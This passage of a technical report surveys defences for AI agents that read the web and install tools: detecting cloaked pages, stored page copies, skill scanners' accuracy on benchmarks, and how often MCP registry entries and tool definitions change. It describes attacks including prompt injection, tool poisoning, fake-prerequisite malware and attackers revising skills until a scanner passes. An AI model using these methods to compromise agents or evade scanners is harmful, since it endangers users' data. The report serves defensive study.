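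The comparison also raises false alarms, because legitimate sites often show different things to different people. A harbour's warning page might use the visitor's language, display local time, adapt to a phone's screen and show a regional advertisement. A shop may quote prices in another currency, and a news site may test two headlines on its readers. Suppose that one page in a thousand uses malicious cloaking, that the comparison catches all of these, and that 5% of legitimate pages also differ enough to trigger it. Checking 10,000 pages would produce about 510 alarms, of which 10 would be real.

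A checker could compare only the facts the task needs, such as the wind speed, in the person's and the agent's copies of a page, and ignore layout and advertisements. This would remove many false alarms, but a new forecast published between the two requests could still cause one. The comparison also doesn't show which copy is correct, so if the person's gives 50 knots and the agent's gives 10, someone has to check another source.

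Zychlinski recommends crawlers that imitate different kinds of visitor, and suggests that agents vary their browser details to disguise themselves. Disguise is difficult because an agent's behaviour can also reveal it. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions, their classifier did much worse, but retraining on delayed sessions restored most of its performance. Disguise also conflicts with the interests of honest site owners, who may want to know when an agent visits so that they can limit or charge for its access, but an agent that identifies itself openly makes cloaking easier.

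### Reading a stored copy

An agent can avoid the live site by reading a copy that a crawler saved earlier. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searches a stored index by default, and OpenAI's developer documentation lists reduced exposure to prompt injection as a reason. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that lets organisations restrict ChatGPT's searches to stored pages. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, does the same. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and was extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, by June, according to Willison (2026).

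Storing a copy of a web page makes review easier because the reviewer and the agent can read the same text. A scanner can examine the copy before any agent opens it, and investigators can return to it after an incident. The site's owner can't change the copy halfway through a task, and can't tell which agent is reading it or when.

Lockdown Mode is mainly meant to stop private data from leaking through web requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that reading stored pages keeps these requests inside the company's network. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that stored pages can still contain planted instructions, and the Codex documentation tells developers to keep treating search results as untrusted.

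If a site recognises a crawler and sends it an altered page, every agent that uses the stored copy will read the altered version. The experiment by Seiden and colleagues demonstrates this for harmless facts. At Time, the content of the copy depends on who made it, since Google's crawler receives the same page as a person while OpenAI's receives the version with advertisements. A company that stores pages could fetch each one under several identities and compare the results before saving it, so that later readers would not have to repeat the comparison.

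Stored copies can be out of date. If a crawler visits the harbour's page once every 24 hours, a new storm warning takes 12 hours on average to reach the agent, and the storm may have arrived by then. Vaughan (2026), in *Indexed Web Search*, gives the example of a software library that released an incompatible version yesterday, which the stored page may not mention. Codex gained an intermediate mode in June 2026 to ease this trade-off. More frequent crawling keeps the copies fresher but leaves less time to review each one before agents use it.

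Agents may also keep reading malicious text from storage for weeks after a site's owner removes it. Seiden and colleagues took ten of their sites offline and told all crawlers to stay away from the other ten, but 12 of the 18 chatbots still gave out details from both groups.

An agent can't use a stored copy of a page for some tasks, such as buying a ticket or logging in to an account. It has to use the live page, which may change between when the agent reads it and when it clicks. An agent limited to stored pages also can't read pages missing from the index, and OpenAI advises users to supply that material themselves or switch to live search.

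### Listed sites and saved hashes

Codex also lets developers restrict the agent to a list of approved sites. This works well for narrow jobs, such as checking the harbour's forecast, because the agent can't reach a stranger's cloaked page. But approving a site doesn't guarantee that its content is safe. The site can change its pages, carry comments and advertisements written by others, or be taken over by an intruder. A reputable publisher may also treat agents differently from people, as Time does. For open-ended research, the list would have to be so long that it offered little protection.

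An application can also keep a hash of each page the agent reads. An investigator can't recover the page's text from the hash, so the application should save the text as well. After a harmful action, the investigator could then see what the agent had read, even if the site now shows everyone a clean page.

Using the hash to block changed pages is less practical. Time's advertisements include a new identification number at every request, so the page's hash differs each time even when the article is the same. The application could hash only the part that matters to the task, such as the price next to a "buy" button, and check it again before acting. That would catch a price that changed during the task. But a cloaking site could send the agent the same false price both times, and the hashes would match.

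## How well scanners detect malicious tools and skills

ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the agent program OpenClaw, listed more than 67,000 skills at the end of May 2026, too many for people to read one by one. Registries of this size rely on scanners, programs that look for malicious content in a tool or skill, usually before anyone installs it. A scanner only estimates whether an item is harmful, whereas comparing two hashes gives a definite answer. Scanners can miss a malicious skill or flag a harmless one.

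### Four ways to scan

Suppose the weather tool came as a skill, with an instruction file and a script that copies saved passwords to an outside address. A scanner could examine it in four ways, and many products combine several of them:

- Match known patterns. VirusTotal, a Google service, runs about 70 antivirus engines over the files, and other scanners search for suspicious commands or phrases. This is usually quick and works well on copies of known malware. But a rule that looks for programs reading saved passwords also fits an honest password manager.
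- Trace data through the code, from the line that reads the passwords to the line that sends something out. This can connect two steps that look ordinary separately, though only in programming languages the scanner supports. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) combines the technique with test runs to find accidental flaws in MCP servers, and it raised no false alarms on servers without known flaws.
- Ask a language model to judge. The model can read the instructions together with the code and notice that a forecast doesn't require passwords. Its verdict depends on which model the scanner uses and can change from one run to the next.
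- Run the skill in a sandbox and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and where it connects. This shows what the script does, however innocent its description, but only for that run. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, warn that a run without harmful actions doesn't prove a skill harmless.

Most published tests cover skills. Scanners for MCP servers often read only the list of tools a server advertises. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested one such scanner but had to exclude 2,068 sessions from the comparison because there was no server to scan. In those sessions, the text reached the agent through files, web pages, memory or similar routes.

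### Three scanners over one registry

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills from a 31 May 2026 snapshot. VirusTotal looked for known malware. A static analyser, which reads files without running them, searched for dangerous patterns in text and code. NVIDIA's SkillSpector used fixed rules and a language model to judge the risks posed by each skill's instructions and capabilities.

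| Scanners that flagged the skill | Number of skills |
|---|---|
| None | 31,853 |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 |
| Static analyser only | 805 |
| Any two | 5,979 |
| All three | 468 |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, more than half. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, usually SkillSpector, because it flagged almost half the registry. The other two scanners also rarely flagged the same skills. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 and the static analyser 4,434, but only 586 skills were flagged by both. About 343 would have overlapped by chance.

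Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each scanner covers. Antivirus engines look for malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive powers. One skill in the data uses the login session already open on the computer to copy a user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub judged it clean. Both results make sense, because SkillSpector flags skills that are risky even if they aren't malicious, and this one has access to private data but openly states what it does with it.

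ClawHub's own verdicts seem to support this explanation. It classed 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. However, an automated reviewer, nearly always GPT-5.5, reached these verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so it may have agreed with VirusTotal only because it relied on VirusTotal's results. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that the published data include no human verdicts that could settle the matter. They also have an interest in the answer, because they work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

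A scanner can give different verdicts on the same skill, which coverage can't explain. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran SkillSpector three times on the same 129 skills, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6. Its verdict changed for 57.4% of them. On six other sets of skills, the share was between 12% and 42%. ClawHub may run SkillSpector with a different model, so these rates don't apply directly to its registry, but some of the disagreement there is probably error. Measuring how much requires skills already known to be malicious or safe.

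### Results on labelled skills

In June 2026, Guo, Jia and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones for *MalSkillBench*. They found 703 of the malicious skills in public registries and took 27 from scanners' own test suites. A language model wrote the other 3,214, each of which had to pass a check in a sandbox to be included.

Yang and colleagues published a second comparison in November, using 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Two of the datasets came from MalSkillBench, so the comparisons are not fully independent. In the table, "detected" is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless skills that it flagged. Ranges show the results with three language models.

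| Scanner | Method | Detected, June | False alarms, June | Detected, November | False alarms, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | Patterns and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | – | – |
| Cisco | Patterns, data tracing and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| Cisco, no language model | Patterns and data tracing | 35.6% | 9.6% | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language-model agent | 86.6% | 15.5% | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
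| skill-vetter | Language-model agent | – | – | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |
| SkillSpector | Patterns and language model | – | – | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| SkillScan-Security | Patterns | 84.0% | 63.6% | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Snyk | Patterns | 28.7% | 2.1% | – | – |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% | – | – |
| ClawHub's own rules | Patterns | – | – | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Scanners that use a language model detect far more malicious skills than scanners that use fixed rules, mainly because many of these skills give their harmful instructions in ordinary language, which fixed rules tend to miss. Most language-model scanners also raise more false alarms. VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate may be partly because the harmless skills in MalSkillBench were popular ones that had passed ClawHub's screening, and ClawHub uses VirusTotal.

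A scanner's false-alarm rate varies from test to test. Cisco's scanner with a language model flagged about 17% of harmless skills in one of the table's two tests and 37% in the other. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports 54% on SkillTrustBench, a collection introduced in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026). Truong-Le and colleagues, who used a small language model, got 40 false alarms on 60 harmless skills, or 67%. These tests used different harmless skills, models and rules for counting a flag.

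### Why scanners get skills wrong

Yang and colleagues reviewed the errors by hand. The most common cause of false alarms, at 36% of the findings they examined, was a skill accessing passwords, keys or local settings that it had a good reason to use. For example, a scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because the skill sent an access key to the calling service that had issued it.

The four scanners that used a language model had found the malicious content in between 64% and 90% of the malicious skills they failed to block. They either rated the finding too low to block the skill or dismissed it in a later review. In some cases, the reviewing model identified the instructions as harmful but let the skill through because the folder contained no program that carried them out.

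Better instructions to the model can correct some of these mistakes. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompt and ran it with GPT-5.4 on 150 new harmless skills from MalSkillBench, false alarms fell from an average of 66 to 9. The revised version also missed fewer malicious skills. The improvement was less reliable on a benchmark they had not used in their error analysis. There the revised version missed about 32 of 154 malicious skills with GPT-5.4 and 114 with Qwen3.6, which was slightly worse than before the change.

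*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with unfamiliar material. Simple text classifiers were trained on some public collections of skills and tested on others. They still caught about 95% of malicious skills but flagged more than 60% of harmless ones, apparently because the harmless skills followed unfamiliar conventions. The paper also tested three ready-made scanners, run without language models. Two detected less than 3% of the malicious skills, and the third detected 25% but flagged half of the harmless ones. However, all three received only the main instruction text, so they could not detect malicious code in separate scripts.

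### Whether running the skill helps

A sandbox can reduce false alarms because it shows whether a suspicious instruction leads to a suspicious action. Truong-Le and colleagues measured this on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, using the same language model to judge them each time. With only the skill's content, the model's F1 score was 0.70. Adding the record of a sandbox run raised the score to 0.85, and also adding pattern-matching results raised it to 0.89. The full system detected 68 of the malicious skills and flagged five harmless ones. Cisco's scanner with its language model also detected 68, but with the 40 false alarms mentioned above. Truong-Le and colleagues' sandbox blocks dangerous actions and records the attempts, so it can detect an attack without letting it succeed.

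SkillSentry, which also runs each skill and watches the effects, detected 96% of harmful skills on SkillTrustBench. These results come from the systems' own developers, as do the strongest results elsewhere. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* that their scanner flagged all 78 malicious skills in their test and none of the 22 harmless ones. Its sandbox runs confirmed harmful behaviour in only six of the 78, so most of the detections relied on a language model reading the skills. The share of skills in which the model found a vulnerability ranged from 35% to 95%, depending on which model they used.

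### Crude campaigns and patient attackers

The malicious skills that Guo and colleagues found in public registries were much less varied than the ones they generated. Of the 703, 86.3% used a fake prerequisite, meaning their instructions required the user or agent to first install a helper program that was actually malware. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills, and many were near-copies. After Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, 193 remained, and they could confirm only 148 of those as malicious. The 86.3% is therefore a share of uploads and is weak evidence of how many separate attackers chose the method.

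VirusTotal detected 87.9% of these 703 skills, compared with 21.6% of the whole benchmark. It detected nearly all the skills that delivered malware but only 9% of those that stole passwords and keys by other means. It would have ranked among the best scanners in a test limited to skills from registries.

Attackers can do better than these campaigns. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026) reports that the firm got malicious test skills past several deployed scanners. It argues that the underlying problem is that the scanner stays fixed while the attacker tries one version after another until one passes. If each version independently has a 10% chance of passing, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one gets through. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer attempts. If the scanner is open source, the attacker can test versions privately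 and submit only the one that passes to the registry.

Scanners still remove crude mass campaigns, which account for most of the malicious skills researchers have found in registries so far. If an attacker uploads hundreds of near-identical skills, an antivirus check that takes few resources to run can catch most of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that current scanners give "meaningful protection", while Trail of Bits expects better ones to help "at the margins". The two assessments mostly concern different kinds of attacker. Nobody adjusted the malicious skills in the benchmarks to get past a particular scanner, whereas Trail of Bits adjusted its skills to do so. Trail of Bits tested only a handful of skills, so its results show that a determined attacker can succeed but not how often scanners fail.

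For agents with access to sensitive material, Trail of Bits advises organisations to avoid open marketplaces, choose skills from a curated collection, pin their versions and control who may add or update them. It publishes such a collection itself.

### How many flags are right

When malicious skills are rare, most of the flags from even an accurate scanner are false alarms, as with checks for cloaked web pages. If 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious, a scanner that detects 90% of malicious skills and has a 5% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the 100 malicious skills and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

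A pass from this scanner is more informative. Ten of the 9,415 skills that pass are malicious, so a randomly chosen one has about a 1 in 940 chance of being malicious, down from 1 in 100 before scanning.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common malicious skills are, which nobody knows precisely. The rate is 0.3% according to ClawHub's automated verdicts, and only about 5% of flags would then be correct. An earlier audit by Koi Research, which Koc and colleagues cite, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, and at that rate about 71% of flags would be correct. For the same reason, when researchers use a scanner to count malicious tools in a registry, most of the tools they count may be harmless.

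Suppose 1% of 10,000 skills were malicious. At the rates Guo and colleagues measured, Sentry would flag about 2,400 skills, 98 of them malicious. VirusTotal would flag about 32, of which 22 would be malicious, and would miss the other 78 malicious skills. A registry could use VirusTotal's flags to block skills automatically, but it could hardly do so with Sentry's, because that would remove almost a quarter of its harmless skills. If it showed Sentry's flags to users as warnings instead, they would soon learn that nearly all were wrong.

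Running several scanners doesn't remove the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Koc and colleagues recommend layers of different checks, but if one flag is enough to block a skill, each added scanner adds false alarms. Guo and colleagues tested a rule that flagged a skill only when a leading skill scanner and two general-purpose security tools all agreed. False alarms fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but detection fell to about 36%. In the example, roughly a fifth of the flagged skills would be malicious, and 64 of the 100 malicious skills would go undetected.

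### What a scan can cover

A scanner can only check what exists at the time of the scan. A registry can scan each new version of a skill and store the result with a hash of the files.

The outside packages, hosts and documents that a skill relies on can change without a new upload, so nothing prompts another scan. A fake prerequisite can work the same way, because the skill may only link to a program stored elsewhere, and whoever controls that address can replace the program after the scan. Running the skill in a sandbox tests only the program and replies that outside hosts supply during that run. Even a scanner that made no errors would have this limit, since there may be nothing harmful to find when it runs.

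## How often registered tools change

A scan result describes a tool as it was on the day of the scan, so how long the result stays useful depends on how often publishers change their tools. Two researchers measured this on the official MCP registry in 2026. One found that about 12% of entries changed within a month, and the other found that half of the servers with several versions had changed. The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different sets of servers.

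### The official registry over 89 days

A registry entry gives a server's name and version number, a description of at most 100 characters, and the packages or web addresses that applications use to reach it. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 copies of the registry saved from 30 April to 28 July 2026, as it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Bharti hashed each whole entry and, separately, its description. A server counted as changed if its hash differed from the starting value at any point in the following weeks.

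| Time since first look | Any part of the entry changed | Description changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable. Three non-overlapping 30-day periods gave similar results for the whole entry (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%), whereas the 89-day figures are based on servers listed when the registry was new and small.

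The most active 5% of servers made 61% of the changes, while about three-quarters of servers never changed. New servers also changed more often than established ones. Among the 5,594 servers that Bharti could follow through their first ten weeks, the rate of change fell from 20.2 per 1,000 servers a day in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. The rate for descriptions alone fell from 3.6 to 0.7. A review done in a server's first week is therefore much more likely to need repeating soon than one done when the server is two months old.

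### Why the daily rate misleads

On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. It is tempting to turn this into a monthly figure by assuming that 98.535% of the unchanged entries survive each day, which gives

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%

of entries changed after 30 days. That is three times the measured 11.9%. By day 89, the same method predicts 73%, when the measured figure is 19%.

The formula assumes that every server is equally likely to change on any given day, regardless of whether it has changed before. Suppose 15 servers in a registry of 1,000 change each day. After a month, about 36% of the servers will have changed at least once if each day's 15 are random, but only 1.5% if the same 15 change every day. The official registry lies between these extremes, because Bharti recorded 15,805 changes across 4,652 servers, an average of 3.4 per server.

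About four-fifths of entries were still unchanged after 89 days. The compounded rate wrongly implies that half of all entries change within about 47 days, so an organisation that relied on it would expect half of its reviews to be out of date by then.

### A census of every version

For *Same Name, Different Server* (September 2026), Kraishan downloaded the whole registry as it stood in August, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, one for each published version. Kraishan compared the description, packages and remote addresses in each version of a server with those in the next. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 4,547 (51.1%) had changed at least one of these.

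The other 12,743 servers had only one published version, so there was nothing to compare it with. If they are included, the 4,547 changed servers make up 21.0% of the census, which is close to the other study's figure.

| | Bharti | *Same Name, Different Server* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 89 days, April to July 2026 | 11 months, September 2025 to August 2026 |
| What counts as a change | Any field of the entry | Description, packages or remote addresses |
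| Servers that changed at any time | 24.8% of 18,748 | 21.0% of 21,643 |
| Servers that changed their description | 8.6% | 15.0% |

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) quotes the 8.6% from Bharti's study. The census has a higher figure for descriptions, probably because it covers a longer period. Bharti's figure for all changes is slightly higher despite the shorter period, perhaps because a new version number alone changed an entry's hash.

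Other counts of the registry support the correction. Lane (2026) found in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* that 59.5% of 20,359 servers had published exactly once. Sinha (2026) shows in *MCP Registry Census* that counting version records instead of servers can badly distort a result. On 28 August the registry held 84,241 version records for 25,423 servers, including 1,175 for a single server. About 75% of descriptions looked like duplicates when counted by record, but fewer than 4% did when counted by server.

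Among the servers that changed in the census, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that users who review a server at installation are typically reviewing one that had already changed that day. This would be true only for users who install a server on the day it first appears. The zero-day median fits better with Bharti's evidence that publishers correct new entries many times and then mostly leave them alone.

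### Silent changes and new hosts

Kraishan calls a change "silent" if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes, and found at least one such change in 40.6% of the servers with several versions. The definition includes every rewritten description, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten their description, so the 40.6% mostly measures ordinary editing and doesn't show how many publishers tried to hide anything.

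A move to another host is a more worrying change. In the census, 370 servers (4.2% of those with several versions and 1.7% of all servers) kept their registry name but changed the host of their remote address. Most of these moves were probably routine, such as a switch to another hosting company. But the registry entry would look the same if an attacker had taken over the publisher's account and pointed the name at another machine. In either case, an application that looks up the server by name would reach the new host, and the user would get no warning.

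The registry makes it hard for a stranger to claim someone else's name. About 72% of names are tied to a GitHub account and the rest to a web domain whose ownership the registry has checked. Bharti also found 778 cases where a name disappeared from the registry and came back, which might indicate a new owner. Some part of the entry had changed in only 43 of these cases, including the description in 12, so most of the disappearances were probably technical faults. Neither study has data on who controlled an account, so neither can show whether any server changed owners.

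Kraishan recommends that the registry treat a new host as a major change that requires the user's consent again. Until the registry does this, applications can pin a server's host and packages and alert the user if either changes. These alerts would be fairly rare, and a user could ask the publisher about a new host through another channel before accepting it.

Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of having a serious code weakness flagged by Kraishan's scanner. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both and that frequent changes could be an easy-to-check warning sign. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code, which predicts scanner findings on its own, so the true link may be weaker.

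### Tool definitions, which the registry doesn't record

The registry's format has no field for tool definitions, so none of the 72,606 version records contains one. Neither registry study therefore covers these definitions, which are the text most open to poisoning. Some of the servers that never changed in Bharti's data may have had all their definitions rewritten.

Lane points out that the registry's rules for version numbers and deprecation also apply only to whole servers. A publisher can mark a server as deprecated but not an individual tool.

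*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available measurement of changes in tool definitions. It compares the tools in 9,273 past versions of 515 servers from the package registry npm. By the latest version, 32.5% of the tools in the servers' first versions had changed and another 22.1% were gone. (The paper's introduction describes the combined 54.6% as "deleted or replaced", which doesn't match this breakdown.) The most common changes were edits to a tool's description and the addition of new tools.

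These figures can't be converted into a monthly rate because the time between first and latest version differs from server to server. Liu and colleagues started with 1,461 packages and kept only those they could run, which may favour well-maintained servers. Even so, tool definitions appear to change much more than registry descriptions do.

Changes made without malicious intent can also make agents perform worse. Liu and colleagues had a language model update 123 servers over five rounds in the style of real developers, with instructions to keep the original functions working. On a ten-point scale of task completion, GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. Before the updates, it searched all trains between the two cities. After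 a new sentence in the ticket tool's definition mentioned that it could look up station codes first, it did so and then searched only one pair of stations. An organisation that watches for changed definitions may therefore prevent ordinary failures as well as attacks.

Nobody appears to have published a complete history of tool definitions for the official registry. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset that links servers to the projects that use them, includes tool input formats collected from live servers, and repeating that collection regularly could start such a history. Even a complete history would miss changes in the code behind the definitions, such as the changed answers that Chen and colleagues found in 7 of 59 tools whose servers stayed at the same version.

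### Servers that disappear

Remote servers can also stop responding. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 servers hosted on the platform Smithery every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found 464 working MCP servers on the public internet on 21 July 2026 and could no longer reach 193 of them (41.6%) three days later. Many of these were probably short-lived tests or programs on developers' own laptops, though a temporary fault during the second scan would also have made servers unreachable.

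Registry entries last much longer than this. Only 133 servers, or 0.7% of the registry's final size, had left by the end of Bharti's 89-day period. An entry can therefore remain unchanged long after its server has stopped working. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* most often excluded sampled servers because they never started.

A monitoring system that identifies servers by web address will lose track of many of them, and a server that returns at a new address will look like a different one. The registry name is a better identifier for servers that have one, and the publisher's signature would be better still, because it doesn't depend on where the server runs.

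Padilla's scanner also checks for tool definitions that change during a session. It requests the list of tools twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a tool call, and reports any unannounced difference in the tools' names or input formats. The test doesn't compare descriptions, so it would miss a change to their wording alone. The published results combine this test with several others for tool poisoning, so they don't show how many servers failed it.

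### Changes to skills

Skills are easier to monitor than MCP tools because the text the agent reads is in the files that the registry or code repository distributes. Anyone with two versions can compare them line by line.

Studies of skills also find that most change little. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills in 856 code repositories and found a median of two revisions between the first and last versions. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) reports that changes on GitHub are concentrated in a small group of skills closely tied to particular software projects. It also found that edits made for security reasons rarely reduced any risk the researchers could observe.

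A skill's version count is a poor measure of how much it has changed. Among the software-engineering skills from ClawHub in *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), 969 had a single version and one had 72. Some of the skills with many versions had developed substantially, but others were the same content released repeatedly.

### Choosing what to re-check

A few servers account for most of the changes, so a company that runs a scanner might save effort by re-checking only the servers that changed most in the past. To test this, Bharti ranked servers by their changes during the first 44 or 60 days and counted how many later changes would have been caught by re-checking only the top 5%.

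Among servers already in the registry, the top-ranked 5% included 26% to 29% of those that later changed in any way, but only about 20% of those whose description changed. Descriptions are the part a registry scanner reads. Around half of all the servers that later changed were new arrivals with no history to rank. When these are included, re-checking the top 5% caught only about one in ten of the servers whose description changed.

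Servers that have changed their description before are more likely to change it again. In one comparison, 13.8% of servers that had changed their description in the first half of the period did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the rest. But very few servers have changed theirs before. If 50 of 1,000 servers have done so, then at these rates about 7 of the 50 will change their description again, and about 27 of the other 950 will change it for the first time. Re-checking only the 50 would catch about 20% of the changes. Re-checking more servers doesn't help much, because past changes don't show which of the other 950 are more likely to change.

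Bharti recommends storing each verdict with a hash of the text it applies to, and repeating the check whenever the hash changes. Periodically rechecking the whole registry would cover new entries and anything the hash comparison missed. In the last 30 days of the study, descriptions changed 38.7 times a day, or 2.04 times a day per 1,000 entries. (The first version of the paper gave about half this number because it left out new servers and counted repeated changes only once.) Rechecking the whole registry every week would take about 2,700 checks a day, roughly 70 times as many as checking only the changed descriptions.

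A fixed expiry date isn't enough to catch outdated verdicts. Of the 18,543 current verdicts from Bharti's scanner, 747 referred to descriptions that were no longer in the registry, and only 13 of those had passed their expiry date. About half of the 747 were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Comparing hashes would expose both these verdicts and the ones that became outdated later, provided the scanner compares against a fresh copy. When Bharti first compared the hashes, differences in spacing caused 34 false alarms.

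Bharti runs this scanner as a commercial service and so stands to gain from frequent re-checking. The recommendation is based on registry data that Bharti has published, so others can test it.

### The workload for 50 servers

An organisation that uses 50 servers from the registry could expect 50 × 2.04/1,000 ≈ 0.10 description changes a day, or about one every ten days. The table applies Bharti's other rates to the same 50 servers.

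| When the organisation re-checks a server | Checks in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Its description changes, at the average rate for the registry | 3 |
| Its description changes, if all 50 servers are about ten weeks old | 1 |
| Any part of its entry changes, at the typical daily rate | 22 |
| Any part of its entry changes, if all 50 are about ten weeks old | 10 |
| Once a month, whether or not it has changed | 50 |
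| Once a week, whether or not it has changed | 214 |

If each check takes 20 minutes, re-checking every changed description would take about an hour a month. The actual figure could vary a lot between organisations, because a single very active server can produce more changes than the other 49 combined. An organisation could also reduce the 22 checks by letting new version numbers pass without review and reviewing only changes of host or package, which matter most.

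This workload covers only the registry's short descriptions, but the organisation also needs to pin the tool definitions that its agents read. The 123 servers in Liu and colleagues' benchmark had about ten tools each, so 50 similar servers would have about 500 definitions. Nobody has measured how often these change, but the organisation could find its own rate by logging their hashes for a few weeks before it decides how many reviewers it needs.

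### Popularity as a sign of safety

Many people judge a tool by its popularity, for example by the number of stars its code has on GitHub. To test whether popularity is a good guide to security, Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, such as accepting connections without a password.

Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 165 of them correct, a precision of 0.56. Precision ranged from 0.93 for dependencies without a fixed version to 0.17 for places where an attacker could supposedly insert commands. The sample contained 42 findings from each of seven classes, although some classes are much more common than others. Weighting each class by the number of servers it affected raises the overall precision to about 0.68. Kraishan corrected for these errors class by class, which lowered the share of servers with a serious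 weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers, but it could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories and would miss disguised instructions. Counting only those repositories, the result is compatible with undisguised poisoning in up to about 0.09% of them, about three times the upper limit that Kraishan gives.

The number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings. When Kraishan divided the servers into ten equal groups by stars, the share with a serious finding was lowest in the most popular group, at 7.5%, and highest in the second-least popular group, at 18.6%. More than 7,000 servers have no stars, so the two least popular groups must both consist entirely of such servers, and popularity can't explain the difference between them. This casts doubt on Kraishan's suggestion that servers in the second-least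 popular group may have just enough users to be deployed but too few to attract scrutiny.

Among servers of similar size and age, popularity seems to offer some protection. The odds of a serious finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers tend to have more code, and having ten times as many files raised the odds more than fourfold, partly because a scanner finds more matches in more text. Stars, size, age and the other visible details together explained very little of the variation between servers.

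Most of these findings are accidental weaknesses, so the census doesn't show whether popular servers are less likely to turn malicious. An attacker might prefer a popular server, because a single change would reach more users. An organisation can reasonably use stars to choose between two similar tools, but after installing the popular one, it should monitor it as closely as it would the other.

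## Attacks found in real use, and when the harmful content arrived

Most changes in a registry are ordinary edits, but a few are attacks. The evidence so far suggests that most malicious MCP servers were harmful from the first version anyone examined, so a review before installation could have caught them. Others started out harmless and turned harmful after that review, either days later or after a few calls.

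### The OX Security survey

Between July and October 2026, the security company OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components, including packages from npm and PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% of the MCP servers were malicious in the first version OX observed. This figure can only refer to servers OX had flagged, not to all those in the survey. The magazine also reports that 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code.

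Taken at face value, the 82% figure supports vetting tools before they enter a registry. A reviewer would have found nothing malicious in the other 18% at first. But even a server that is malicious from the start can be hard to catch if the reviewer sees only its definitions and replies. If both percentages cover the same servers, at least 49% (82 + 67 − 100) were malicious when first seen and ran where a reviewer couldn't read the code.

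Some of these servers could be identified from their wording. OX found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the flagged MCP servers, and code that runs during installation or loading in 16%. Among the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% contained code that runs during installation or loading, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out. A check for suspicious installation code, designed for ordinary software packages, would therefore have found nothing in the skills.

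### Why "first observed" may not mean first published

Researchers can first examine a server after it has already changed. If a server is published in April, altered in June and first examined in July, they will count it as malicious from the first observed version, although it was clean for two months. Early changes are especially easy to miss because publishers change new registry entries most often in their first week.

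The email tool postmark-mcp, described below, was harmless for about two days after publication. A survey that downloads every package once a week, on a day unrelated to publication, has a 2 in 7 chance (29%) of downloading it during those two days. Otherwise, the first version downloaded is the harmful one.

False alarms could also inflate the 82%, because a harmless server with risky-looking wording has usually had that wording from the start. If 30 of every 100 flagged servers were false alarms of this kind, only 52 of the 70 malicious ones, or 74%, would have been malicious when first seen. A survey also misses any server that appears harmless whenever a scanner visits. All these errors understate the share of servers that turned harmful later, which is probably above 18%.

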